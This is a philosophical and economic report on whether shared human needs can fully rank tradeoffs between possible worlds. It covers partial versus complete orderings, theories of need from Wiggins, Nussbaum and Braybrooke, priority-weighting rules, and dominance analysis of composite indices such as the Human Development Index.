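# Shared human needs and the ranking of tradeoffs: complete order or partial agreement

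## The question, and what partial and complete rankings are

Human beings share a biology, and so share needs for food, safety, health and the company of others. A need here means something whose lack seriously harms a person, whatever that person wants. Moral philosophers and welfare economists disagree about how fully shared needs can rank possible outcomes. Some think these needs are enough, in principle, to determine which of any two outcomes is better. Others think the needs settle many comparisons but leave the rest open, however much biology we learn.

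Nearly everybody thinks a country with enough to eat is better than the same country in a famine, if nothing else differs. Suppose both versions of the country have enough to eat, but in one the police may search any house they like and murders are rare, while in the other the police need a warrant and there are somewhat more murders. People disagree about which is better, even though they have the same kind of body and the same fear of violent death, because they differ on how much freedom a given gain in safety is worth.

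In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) gives a historical example of the same contrast. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for the abolition of slavery. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger role after abolition than Wollstonecraft would have liked, but they could still agree firmly on ending slavery. Sen thinks people can agree in the same way on removing famines and preventable epidemics.

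In this report, a *world* is a complete way things could be for everyone concerned. A *tradeoff* is a choice in which more of one good, or more for one person, means less of another good or less for another person.

### Ties and unranked pairs

A ranking of worlds uses a single relation, "at least as good as", which has to be transitive: whenever x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, x must also rank at least as high as z. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "better" is transitive. Most people on both sides of the present question accept transitivity. In *The case for comparability*, for example, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) find the alleged counterexamples much less compelling than the principle.

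For any two worlds x and y, we can ask whether x is at least as good as y and whether y is at least as good as x. If only one answer is yes, one world is better than the other. If both are yes, the worlds are equally good, or *tied*. If both are no, the worlds are an *unranked pair*. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) gives these definitions in mathematical form. A *complete ranking* has no unranked pairs, while a *partial ranking* may have some.

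Two worlds can be unranked even when no information is missing. In Sen's smallest example, x is better than z, y is better than z, and neither x nor y is at least as good as the other. Every statement about these three worlds has a definite truth value, and "x is at least as good as y" and its reverse are both false.

Mathematicians also speak of a *strict total order*, which puts one of any two items above the other and so forbids ties. Nobody needs to defend a ranking that strict. Suppose two strangers are alike in every way that matters, and one of them falls ill. The outcome looks equally bad whichever of them it is, and it would be silly to insist that one case must be worse. The serious dispute is about a complete ranking that allows ties.

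That makes it important to tell a tie from an unranked pair, since a person may say "neither is better" in both cases. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* introduces the subject with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. To many people it doesn't seem to be, so the careers were not equal in the first place. Likewise, a person who cannot choose between the two countries above will probably still be unable to choose if the safer one gets an extra public park.

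The test relies on the judgment that the improved option is not better, but someone might report the same judgment only because they lack knowledge or are using a vague word. Some philosophers hold that such judgments always come from ignorance or vagueness.

In the usual story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves because it can't choose between two equally good haystacks. Sen prefers a version in which the donkey can't work out which stack is better. He remarks that the usual reading makes the donkey "much more asinine than we need to assume", since it would lose nothing by choosing either stack if they were equally good.

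### What people can share without sharing a ranking

The claim that human beings have the same values may mean that they agree on which things are good and which are bad. It may mean that they also agree that more of each good is better, other things being equal. Or it may mean that they agree on *exchange rates*, meaning how much of one good makes up for losing a unit of another. Only agreement on exchange rates comes near to settling tradeoffs, and people can agree in the other two ways without it.

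For example, suppose we score safety and freedom from 0 to 10. The country with the powerful police gets 8 for safety and 4 for freedom, and the country with warrants gets 6 and 7. Ann counts a point of safety as worth two points of freedom, so her totals are 20 and 19 and she prefers the first country. Ben counts the two goods equally, so his totals are 12 and 13 and he prefers the second. Ann and Ben agree that safety and freedom are both good and that more of each is better. They would therefore both rank a third country that scores 8 and 7 above the other two, because it at least matches each of them on both goods and beats each on one (economists call this dominance). But they will disagree about the original pair as long as one of them values a point of safety at more than 1.5 points of freedom and the other values it at less.

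Real disagreements often have this form. In *Justice As Fairness*, the political philosopher John Rawls describes a disagreement within democratic thought. The tradition he associates with Locke gives greater weight to freedom of conscience, basic rights of person and property, and the rule of law. The one he associates with Rousseau gives greater weight to equal political liberties and public life. Rawls admits that the contrast is stylized and historically inaccurate. Each side can value the goods that the other weights more heavily.

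In *Convergence and Compromise*, the research group Forethought expects only very limited moral convergence. It grants that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts, as when two people differ on legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. It also grants that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy. Ann and Ben show why convergence could still be very limited. They have no factual dispute, and more information about either country would not change their views.

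In the hard cases, the trouble is that no reason puts one option above the other, not that safety and freedom lack a common unit. Sen points out that a person who loves bananas and hates apples picks the banana without any unit for measuring both.

One person's ranking can also be partial. Ann and Ben each have an exact rate, and the pair is unranked only in the ranking they share. Sen imagines a man named Ashraf who can prevent one of two terrorist acts: the total destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may think as hard as anyone can and conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs, and would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria. So a ranking may be partial because people disagree, or because the reasons don't settle the comparison. These two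 causes are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### The argument from shared needs

Someone who thinks that common biology does yield a complete ranking could argue like this:

1. Biology gives human beings the same needs.
2. These needs have normative weight, meaning that they bear on which worlds are better and on what people ought to do.
3. They rule out many worlds and many rankings of worlds.
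4. What remains is alike enough from person to person to aggregate, that is, to form into one overall ranking.
5. So there is a complete ranking of tradeoffs.

Hardly anyone rejects (1) outright, though a cultural relativist may hold that societies shape much of what their members need. Needs also vary with people's bodies (a diabetic needs insulin and most people don't).

Some opponents of (2) follow David Hume in holding that no "ought" follows from an "is". *On the Naturalistic Fallacy (2004)* quotes a complaint that people use the distinction between facts and values to keep science out of ethics, but still let religion in. Other opponents make evolutionary debunking arguments, which Dale and Saad (2024) examine in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. These arguments use the evolutionary origins of our values to question whether we should trust them. For example, if people care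 about safety because ancestors who cared about it left more children, debunkers ask why anyone should expect that concern to track what is good.

People impressed by moral diversity deny premise (3). According to ProSocial World's *Moral disagreement is universal*, disagreement is what is universal about morality. One example is an Indian politician who offered a $1.5 million bounty for the beheading of an actress over her portrayal of a Hindu queen. This is weaker evidence against (3) than it looks, because (3) is only the claim that needs rule out a lot. The dispute is over which actions are immoral, and people on opposite sides of it may well agree that famine is worse than plenty.

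Many economists reject premise (4) because it requires *interpersonal comparisons*, judgments that one person is better off, or gains more, than another. Piggins and Salles (2007) show why such comparisons are needed with a case based on Sen's work, in which a society has two people, one better off in state X and the other in state Y. If X is much better for the first person and only slightly worse for the second, a planner could reasonably rank X higher, but only by comparing the gain with the loss. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that such comparisons have no scientific content. Pivato answers that crude ones are hard to deny. If Zara, her family and her friends are healthy and safe, while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any notion of well-being. Pivato allows that when two people live in roughly equal circumstances, it may be impossible to tell who is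 better off. Premise (4) needs more than crude comparisons if (5) is to cover every pair, and the economist John Harsanyi tried to derive the finer ones from the idea of a common human nature.

Sen is the main opponent of the last step. He grants that people can agree that economic equity and personal liberty are both important, but denies that they must therefore give them the same relative weights. The moral philosopher Bernard Gert likewise thought that rational people agree on what the harms are but often disagree about which is worse. Isaiah Berlin accepted part of the argument. According to First Things' *The One and the Many*, he thought that human nature limits human ends, which are "many but not infinitely many" and must lie within "the human horizon". He saw no single hierarchy among the ends within those limits.

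Dorr and colleagues accept something like the conclusion without relying on any of the premises. They argue that completeness belongs to the logic of comparative words. If "good" can apply to two things in the same sense, then either one is better or they are equally good, as with "taller". *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to a set of their arguments that starts from the principle that a good thing is always better than a thing that is not good. If Dorr and colleagues are right, there is a complete ranking of worlds, and it exists for creatures with any biology or none. Ann and Ben would learn that one of the two countries is better or that they are equally good, but they would not have learned which from shared needs.

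### Ruling out worlds and ruling out rankings

Premise (3) conflates two ideas, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. The first is that needs rule out *worlds*. A world is admissible if it passes some shared test, such as whether everyone's basic needs are met. The second is that needs rule out *rankings*. A ranking is admissible if the shared facts about human beings do not exclude it. They do exclude, for example, a ranking that puts the famine above the same country with enough food.

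Ruling out worlds does little to settle tradeoffs. Both of the well-fed countries may pass the test, and it can't then rank one above the other. It also gives no reason to prefer a famine that kills a thousand people to one that kills a million, since both fail. That preference requires a constraint on rankings, such as that more deaths from hunger are worse, other things being equal.

A partial ordering can still rule out many complete rankings. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum essay on what an AI system should learn when it learns human values, claims that the evolved mechanisms behind people's moral intuitions induce only "an approximate partial ordering on outcomes". A great many complete rankings fit that ordering, but even more do not, such as that of an agent that cares only about making paperclips. In between are rankings that some people could accept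 and others couldn't. The ordering leaves open, among other things, how to balance individual rights against group cohesion, which societies do differently. The essay avoids Hume's objection because it describes what people tend to judge without asserting that they are right, but for the same reason it doesn't support premise (2).

There are thirteen complete rankings of three worlds: six without ties, six in which two of the worlds tie, and one in which all three do. Let z be the famine and x and y the two well-fed countries, and suppose everyone agrees, because of shared needs, that z is worst. This agreement rules out ten of the thirteen rankings, more than three quarters. The remaining three put x above y, y above x, or the two level, so the comparison between x and y, the only one that involves a tradeoff, is exactly as open as before.

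Economists reverse this and use a set of rankings to define a partial one. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, use a set of utility functions, each of which gives every world a number, higher for better. One world is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. They have in mind problems like pandemic response, where people differ on how much inequality matters. On this approach, the shared ranking leaves a pair of worlds unranked if two admissible rankings put them in opposite orders, so (5) follows from (3) only if the surviving rankings never order a pair in opposite ways.

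Premise (4) is supposed to combine the survivors that do. Averaging seems the natural way to do this, but the result depends on which exchange rate is averaged. Ann values a point of safety at two points of freedom and Ben at one, so the average is 1.5, and at that rate the two countries tie. If we instead average what a point of freedom is worth in safety, which is a half for Ann and one for Ben, we get 0.75, and the country with warrants wins by 11.25 to 11. Both calculations give a complete ranking, and nothing in Ann's needs or Ben's favours one over the other.

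## What a need is, and whether needs outrank other goods

Averaging was a problem for Ann and Ben because each of them would trade safety for freedom at some rate. Nobody would need a rate if some goods always came before others, and needs are the obvious candidates. If everyone must have enough food before anyone's wish for a bigger car counts at all, we don't have to decide how much food a bigger car is worth. How much such a rule settles depends on what a need is and on what happens when two needs conflict.

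### Needs and harm

In "Claims of Need", the philosopher David Wiggins distinguishes two senses of "need". In the instrumental sense, a person needs something for almost any purpose, as an arsonist needs a match. In the categorical sense, a person needs whatever they must have to avoid harm, and Wiggins thinks the purpose of avoiding harm is part of what the word means.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Brian Barry denied that the second, categorical sense of "need" is special. He thought "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", so only the ends matter. This fits "Mary needs a hat", where it makes sense to ask what for, much better than "the baby needs its diaper changed", where anyone who asked would seem not to understand what a baby is. The argument from shared needs has to rely on categorical needs because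 they give others a reason to help. John's need for a painkiller when he has a migraine is a reason to give him one, but the arsonist's need for a match is no reason to hand one over.

Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, restates Wiggins's definition more exactly. A person needs something if, at some later time, every realistic future in which they are unharmed is one in which they had it, and there is at least one such future. Realistic futures exclude those that break the laws of nature, those that are out of reach economically, technologically or politically, and some that violate social norms. For example, people need money for shoes partly because stealing shoes isn't acceptable.

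For each need, Wiggins then asks how bad the harm would be, how urgently someone must act to prevent it, whether the need could change or is *entrenched*, and whether a substitute would do. He calls a need *basic* if it comes from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment, or a fact about the human constitution. The needs that matter most morally are the *vital* ones, where the harm is grave, the need is entrenched and hardly anything else would do.

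One of Colton's objections to Wiggins's definition is that it makes needs too vague, whereas we usually speak of needing specific things. Suppose you wake up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. We would ordinarily say you need a campfire and warm clothes, and you could use a dune buggy. But any one of these would save you, so none of them is present in every future in which you are unharmed. On Wiggins's definition, you need only something like "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". This is less of a defect for someone who wants to find needs that all human beings share, since general needs are the most likely to be common to everybody.

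The other objection is about risk. If a bomb has a 70% chance of going off, you need to stay away from it, even though you might go near it and be fine. The same problem comes up with Ann and Ben's two countries. Most people in the one with more murders will never meet a murderer. On Wiggins's definition they don't need the lower murder rate, because in many possible futures they come to no harm without it. Colton would widen the definition so that people can also need what makes them safer.

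Any definition of this kind also has to state how badly a life must be going before we call it harmed. Elizabeth Anscombe thought people need whatever they require to flourish. Colton thinks the ordinary standard is a life that is going well, and other writers ask only for a minimally decent life. Physiologists can work out how little food will starve a person, but not which of these standards to use. The choice matters for any rule that puts needs first, because a higher standard makes more goods count as needs, and these will conflict more often.

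### The same needs, met in different ways

In the best-known attempt to list universal needs, *A theory of human need*, Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) argue that all human beings need physical health and autonomy, meaning the mental ability to weigh their options and choose among them. They reason that nobody can take a full part in any form of life without both. They add a longer list of intermediate needs that serve the basic two, including clean water, protective housing, security in childhood, close relationships, education and safe childbirth.

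The things that meet a need, called *satisfiers*, can differ from place to place. Inuit and people who live among malarial mosquitoes both need protection from threats to their health, but they should take different precautions. So when people in different cultures say they need different things, that isn't good evidence that their needs differ.

Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, explains that relativists can accept a universal need to avoid serious harm but object when somebody specifies what this need consists of. They suspect that the details will come from the theorist's own culture. Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, replies that critics of dictatorship rely on words like "flourish" and "progressive", and that their case becomes circular without a universal theory of need. This gives relativists a reason to want such a theory, but it does not show that any particular list of needs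 is right.

People with the same need can also require different amounts of a resource to meet it. Sen made this point against Rawls, who measured how well off people are by their shares of goods such as income and rights. Two people may have equal shares while one has a disability that makes living more expensive. Sen suggested looking at *functionings*, the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished, and at *capabilities*, the functionings a person is able to choose. In his example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving are equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

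So we should rank worlds by how close people come to being nourished and healthy, not by how much food or medicine each person gets. This removes some apparent disagreement about needs, but it also creates a difficulty, because some people's bodies make poor use of food or medicine, and it can take a great deal to bring them a little closer to health. Human biology explains why they need more, but we can't work out from it how much more to give them.

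### Putting needs first

In *Meeting Needs* (1987), the philosopher David Braybrooke proposed the Principle of Precedence, which says that social policy should attend to needs before mere preferences. It covers only what he called course-of-life needs, which people have throughout their lives whatever their projects are. Adventitious needs, such as a violinist's need for a violin, come from a particular project and don't get the same priority. Braybrooke identified course-of-life needs by asking what a person must have to be a citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list includes food, rest, companionship, education, recreation and freedom from continual fear.

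Martha Nussbaum's version, in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), lists ten capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with others, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. A just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each. Neither money nor a large amount of one capability can make up for too little of another. If a government violates people's religious freedom, they have a claim against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and otherwise secure.

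Nussbaum argues for this on grounds of justice. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2014), she writes that people who fall below a threshold bear "a cost of a very particular sort", because they are victims of injustice. Other people's gains, however large, don't remove that injustice. She builds her list by starting from the idea of human dignity and asking which capacities a decent society should support, so a person could accept every biological fact she mentions and still reject the list. She is explicit that it is quite different from a list of facts about human nature. Human beings have a natural capacity for cruelty, but nobody thinks a child has been "mutilated" if that capacity never develops.

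The thresholds also depend on judgment. Nussbaum lets each country set them, within limits and in keeping with its history, and she has changed her mind about one. She used to think that Germany's past justified a ban on antisemitic speech that would be wrong in the United States. After a campaign in India against Wendy Doniger's book *The Hindus*, she concluded that governments would abuse such exceptions, and she now defends nearly the same high threshold for free speech everywhere. That seems a good reason to change her mind, but it concerns politics rather than anything new she had learned about human needs.

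Suppose we accept a list of needs and their thresholds, and give needs strict priority. We then compare two worlds by how well they meet people's needs, and consider other goods only if the worlds are equal on needs. A world that meets somebody's needs better and nobody's worse ranks higher, even if it satisfies people's wants less. For example, a country should feed its hungry before it builds a second opera house, however much its citizens love opera. This rule settles a very large class of tradeoffs without an exchange rate between needs and wants.

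Strict priority is hard to accept when the unmet part of a need is tiny. Suppose a woman needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,980. In one world she gets the missing 20, about a quarter of a slice of bread. In another she doesn't, but a million people whose needs are already met each gain ten years of healthy life. Strict priority ranks the first world higher, and would do so even if a billion people gained those years.

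Wherever the threshold is set, a very small gain just below it outranks any gain above it. A defender might lower the threshold to 95% because someone at 99% isn't seriously harmed, but the same problem then arises for someone at 94.9%.

Stein's "Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique" (2009) develops this objection with medical examples. Some people will never reach the threshold for health or for a life of normal length, but one more doctor or research project could always help them slightly. Stein calls these *insatiable entitlements*. He quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow as saying that medical procedures may keep people barely alive at a cost that reduces everybody else to poverty. Under strict priority, such spending could continue until everyone else had fallen to their own thresholds. MacIntosh raises the same problem for Braybrooke's theory, where expensive life-saving treatment could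 use up the resources for every other need.

According to Gough, one feature of needs is that they are satiable, meaning that at some point a person has enough. This is true of food for a healthy person, though it is much less true of health for someone whose illness doctors can relieve a little but can't cure.

Nussbaum says that thresholds should be ambitious without being utopian. Stein replies that a single threshold for everyone would have to be "ridiculously low" to avoid insatiable entitlements. Nussbaum rejects a lower threshold for people with severe disabilities because it would give societies an easy excuse for neglecting them. She can also be read as allowing rare exceptions to the priority of entitlements. According to Stein, in *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000) she says only that there is an "extremely strong case" for rejecting a policy that violates an entitlement when another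 policy doesn't. He thinks her later work makes the priority absolute. Allowing exceptions would bring back exchange rates, because somebody would have to say how large a gain above the threshold justifies one.

James Griffin doubted that needs should always come before wants, even when both belong to the same people. He imagined a group of scholars who can have either exercise equipment, which would serve their health, or an extension to their library, which they want more. It would be odd to insist on the equipment. Nussbaum has a partial answer, because her thresholds concern what people are able to do, and she wouldn't force anyone to exercise. But if the scholars have no other way to keep fit, choosing the library leaves them without a capability on her list, and it still seems strange to overrule them.

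### Need against need

Giving needs strict priority is little help in comparing the two countries, because there are needs on both sides. Nussbaum's list includes security against violent assault, under bodily integrity, and "freedom from unwarranted search and seizure", under control over one's environment. The country with the powerful police does better on the first and worse on the second. If both countries are above both thresholds, Nussbaum's theory doesn't rank the two, because she intends it only as an account of the minimum. If each country is below one of the thresholds, two entitlements conflict, and the rule that needs come before wants doesn't apply.

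Braybrooke's principle has the same gap. Neumann, in *Needs Not Rights*, observes that Braybrooke's rules seem indeterminate when the choice is between some people's need for one thing and more people's need for another. In such cases, Neumann's own system suspends the priority of needs and requires whatever produces the most utility. This settles more cases, but it relies on adding up benefits across people, and someone can agree with Neumann about what human beings need while rejecting utilitarianism.

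Stein quotes Nussbaum's view that when a country can't secure all the capabilities, what to do next is "a purely practical question" and no longer one about justice. She calls such a choice tragic because every option wrongs somebody, but one option can still be better. In Aeschylus's play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles must kill his brother or let the whole city be destroyed. Nussbaum thinks killing his brother is a horrible wrong and that the destruction of the city would clearly be worse. She uses the case to correct Sen, who in her account treats tragic choices as ones where neither option ranks above the other. She still thinks he is probably right not to demand a complete ordering. Eteocles's choice shows that a loss can be impossible to make up for and still be the lesser loss. Since no gain cancels the loss on either side of a tragic choice, we need some further reason to prefer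 one option.

She advises changing the options. Poor parents in India kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the child had earned, and nearly eliminated illiteracy. This shows that a conflict between needs need not be permanent. But Kerala resolved the conflict by adding a third option that is better than the first two. Parents in a state without the scheme still have to choose between school and food, and a complete ranking is supposed to cover cases like theirs.

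Another reply is that some needs are more urgent than others. If one patient is bleeding and another has a slow vitamin deficiency, a doctor should see the bleeding patient first. Urgency helps the doctor decide the order when there is time to treat both, but it is much less helpful when there is only enough money to treat one. Suppose the first patient will lose a finger tonight and the deficiency will blind the second in five years. Saving the finger is more urgent, but blindness is the worse harm. Wiggins treats the badness of a harm and the urgency of preventing it as separate matters, and a rule that combined them would need a rate at which one makes up for the other. Most people would probably save the sight, but they would be judging by how bad the harm is, and urgency gives them no reason to do that.

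### One person's need against another's

Conflicts remain even if there is only one need and everyone measures it in the same way. Suppose two people lack 1,000 and 500 kilocalories a day, and there are 600 to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to distribute them "according to need". If each gets a share in proportion to the shortfall, the first gets 400 and the second 200, which leaves them 600 and 300 short. If the aim is to leave them equally short, the first gets 550 and the second 50, and each still lacks 450. If the aim is to reduce the total shortfall, every division does equally well unless one person absorbs food better, in which case that person gets priority. These rules all use the same facts about nutrition.

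Suppose three worlds contain the same ten people, and each person has a score for how well they can meet a basic need. In the first world, all ten are 10 points below the threshold. In the second, two are 60 points below it and the other eight are exactly at it. In the third, the same two are 40 points below and the other eight are still at the threshold.

| World | People below the threshold | Total shortfall | Total of squared shortfalls |
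|---|---|---|---|
| First: ten people, 10 points each | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Second: two people, 60 points each | 2 | 120 | 7,200 |
| Third: two people, 40 points each | 2 | 80 | 3,200 |

The second world is better than the first if we count the people in need, since it has two instead of ten, but worse if we add up their shortfalls, which total 120 instead of 100. Counting people is obviously flawed because it treats the second and third worlds as equally good, even though two people are much worse off in the second. But anyone who rejects it still has to choose between the other columns, which rank the first and third worlds differently. The third is better by total shortfall, but the first is better if we square each shortfall before adding, so that deep need counts for more.

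Each of these rules raises every person's shortfall to some power *p*, adds the results, and ranks the world with the smaller sum higher. Counting the people who fall short is *p* = 0, adding up their shortfalls is *p* = 1, and squaring the shortfalls first is *p* = 2. The ranking of the first and second worlds reverses when *p* is about 0.9, and that of the first and third when it is about 1.16. People who agree on the threshold and on how far below it everyone is can still disagree about *p*.

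Many defenders of needs would choose a *p* above 1, because they think helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. Roger Crisp has defended this view, called *weighted priority*. It is more plausible than strict priority for the worst off, under which no one else would count until the neediest person had caught up. For the two hungry people, one simple version gives each kilocalorie double weight when it goes to the needier person, because that person starts with twice the shortfall.

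Weighted priority faces objections from two sides. It allows relief of enough minor headaches to outweigh one person's kidney transplant. Crisp's solution is to exclude trivial needs until the serious ones have been addressed, and he admits that the key question is where to draw that line. Hassoun (2009), in *Meeting Need*, worries about the opposite result. She imagines that one person, Tamil, lacks 100 units of some necessary good, while 199 others lack one unit each. If the value of a unit equals the number of units the person still lacks, the first unit given to Tamil counts for 100. It would then be better to give Tamil that one unit, leaving a shortfall of 99, than to give 99 other people everything they need. Making the weights steeper to reduce the headache problem worsens Hassoun's, and flattening them has the reverse effect.

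Informal surveys provide some evidence that people favour the worse off. Hassoun asked whether an institution should help a sick child get pain relief or a healthy child get better nutrition, if both would meet the same amount of need. People chose the sick child, but most were somewhat ambivalent and would not help that child however much the other child lost. This supports giving the needs of the worse off a weight above 1 and below infinity, but hardly narrows it further.

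Hassoun proposes considering both the number of people helped and the amount of weighted need relieved. She says this expresses respect for each person as a separate individual. She doesn't say how much weight each consideration should get, and remarks that "a little humility may be better than a lot of precision". This may be wise for a public official, but it deliberately leaves some pairs of worlds unranked.

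The political philosopher David Miller adds equality instead. In Hassoun's account, Miller adds up everybody's unmet need, then adds the gap between each pair of people, and prefers the lowest score. Suppose one person lacks two units, five people lack one unit each, and a seventh lacks nothing. The unmet need is 7 and the gaps add up to 12, for a score of 19. If we make everyone as badly off as the first person, the unmet need rises to 14 but the gaps disappear. The score falls to 14, so Miller's rule counts this as an improvement. Miller partly accepts this result, and thinks that in a fuel shortage it may be all right to throw some fuel away rather than let a few people have more than the rest. Hassoun finds this unacceptable in a principle about meeting needs, since nobody's need has become smaller.

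His rule can also reverse its ranking of two policies when people with no unmet needs join the group. Suppose an institution can give one unit to the person among the same seven who lacks two, or one unit to each of the five who lack one. The first policy scores 12 and the second 14, and lower is better, so Miller's rule favours the neediest person. If four people who lack nothing join, the scores become 36 and 22, and the rule favours the five. Miller defends this because he thinks justice depends on how each person stands in relation to everyone else. He may be right about justice, but the newcomers don't change what any of the original seven needs.

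## How far agreement on needs ranks possible worlds

Miller's rule is unusual because it can favour a world that meets some people's needs less well and nobody's better. Almost every other view about needs rules this out by accepting dominance, which favours a world that is ahead on something and behind on nothing. Dominance is about the least that people with shared needs could agree on. It ranks some pairs of worlds without any exchange rate, and further agreements make it possible to rank more.

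### Dominance

Suppose we give two worlds random scores on *d* needs, with every score independent of the others and no ties. The first world has a 1/2 chance of being ahead on any particular need, so its chance of being ahead on all of them is 1/2 to the power *d*. The second world has the same chance, so the probability that one dominates the other is twice that, or 2 to the power (1 − *d*). This is 1/2 for two needs, 1/16 for five, and 1/512 for ten, the length of Nussbaum's list. Statisticians use the same baseline when they measure whether several quantities rise and fall together. The formula in *Living on the Edge* (2021) takes the probability that one set of scores is below another in every dimension and subtracts 1/2 to the power *d*, the value it would have by chance.

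These figures assume that each need has a single score for the whole world. If each person has their own scores, dominance requires one world to score higher on every need for every person. With ten people and two needs there are twenty scores, and the probability of dominance falls to 1 in 524,288.

Real needs are linked. Dirty water makes children ill, ill children miss school, and a war damages food supplies, hospitals and schools together. A world that is ahead on one need is therefore likely to be ahead on others, which makes dominance more common. For two dimensions, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) show in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that dominance ranks exactly (tau + 1)/2 of all pairs. Tau here is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the two dimensions put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Dominance ranks half of all pairs if tau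 is 0, and 80% if tau is 0.6.

Foster and colleagues also counted how many pairs of countries dominance can rank in several published indices. The best known is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The others measure environmental performance and economic freedom, so they aren't lists of needs, but they show how much the correlations matter.

| Index | Dimensions | Share ranked if scores were independent | Share dominance actually ranks |
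|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 25% | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index, coarse version | 2 | 50% | 47.4% |
| Environmental Performance Index, middle version | 6 | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index, fine version | 10 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 0.2% | 6.5% |

In 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs of countries in the Human Development Index, one country is at least as good as the other on each of health, education and income. Kendall's tau between any two of these dimensions ranges from 0.55 to 0.66.

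Foster and colleagues prove that a longer list of needs does not in itself make worlds harder to rank, though the table may seem to suggest it does. If we list education twice, dominance still ranks the same pairs. Splitting a need into parts makes a difference only when the parts rank worlds differently, as they can when a country has excellent heart surgeons but many deaths in childbirth. A single health score would rank that country against more of its neighbours, but only by averaging the conflicting parts.

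National averages hide conflicts between people in the same way. A country can have better average health and a higher average income than another while its poorest citizens are sicker and poorer than the other country's poorest. So 69.8% is much too high as an estimate of how often one country is better for everybody.

The figure also comes from comparing existing countries, whereas a government compares options it could choose. Suppose it has a fixed budget for clinics and schools and wastes none of it. Any option that does more for health then does less for education, so tau is −1 and dominance doesn't rank any option above another.

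### A range of exchange rates

People can agree on more than dominance without agreeing on an exact exchange rate. In *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, Bellanca and Biggeri (2013) discuss an example from Sen's *Inequality Reexamined*. Four people think a unit of *x* is worth 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of *y*, respectively. They all accept that the rate is at least 1/5 and at most 1/2.

A bundle of one *x* and two *y* and a bundle of two *x* and one *y* each have more of one good, so neither dominates the other. At the highest rate, the first bundle is worth 2.5 units of *y* and the second is worth 2. At the lowest rate, they are worth 2.2 and 1.4. All four people prefer the first bundle, as would anyone who thinks a unit of *x* is worth less than a unit of *y*.

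Every tradeoff between two goods has a break-even rate, at which the options are equally good. Everyone ranks the options the same way if that rate is outside the agreed range, but not if it is inside. For Ann and Ben's two countries, the break-even rate is 1.5 points of freedom for a point of safety, which is between their own rates. If the country with the powerful police scored 6 for freedom instead of 4, it would still have less freedom than the other country, but the break-even rate would fall to 0.5, and both Ann and Ben would prefer the country with the powerful police.

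Agreeing on a range like this can let people rank many more pairs than dominance alone. Suppose the scores on two goods are independent and follow the same bell curve. Dominance alone then ranks half of all pairs. If people also agree that a unit of one good is worth between 1/5 and 1/2 of a unit of the other, they can rank about 91.5% of pairs.

The Human Development Index gives health, education and income a weight of one third each. Foster and colleagues varied the weights but kept each at a quarter or more. They found that 91.8% of pairs of countries stayed in the same order at all of these weights, compared with 69.8% when any weights were allowed. Iceland, for example, was ahead of the United States on health and education but behind on income. An index that counted only income would put the United States first, but no index with weights of at least a quarter would.

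Ireland and Canada were harder to rank. Ireland led Canada by 0.006 on the index, the same margin by which Australia led Sweden. But Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three dimensions, while Ireland was behind Canada on health. Moving five percentage points of weight from education to health, and five from income to health, is enough to put Canada ahead. The size of the gap in overall scores is therefore a poor guide to whether people who weight the dimensions differently would agree on the ranking.

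Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, base a similar test on agreement about the lowest and highest weight each component may have. In the working-paper version (2016), they report that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 failed the test. So people can agree on a range of weights without settling most comparisons.

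Biology excludes some tradeoff rates, but shared needs don't give people a precise range to agree on. Nobody who understood what starvation does to a body would give up a month's food for a slightly lower risk of burglary. Yet there is no sharp line between rates that a human being could hardly hold and rates that reasonable people do hold, and every unusual rate we admit widens the range. If we admit them all, we can rank worlds only by dominance. According to Bellanca and Biggeri, Sen thinks that choosing weights for a whole society takes public discussion and democratic acceptance. That is a sensible way to choose them, but people who agree on a range through discussion haven't deduced it from their needs.

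Sen also observes that a ranking usually becomes complete well before the range has narrowed to a single rate. This is true when there are only a few options. Three options have at most three break-even rates, and the ranking is complete once all of these are outside the range. A parliament choosing between three budgets may therefore never need to know exactly what safety is worth. But if goods can vary continuously and we want to rank every pair of possible worlds, we can always describe two worlds whose break-even rate is inside the range, however narrow it is. Even if Ann and Ben agreed that the rate was between 1.49 and 1.51, their original two countries would still be unranked.

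### Many admissible rankings

Agreement on a range of rates is a special case of a more general rule, under which one world is better than another if at least one admissible ranking places it higher and none places it lower.

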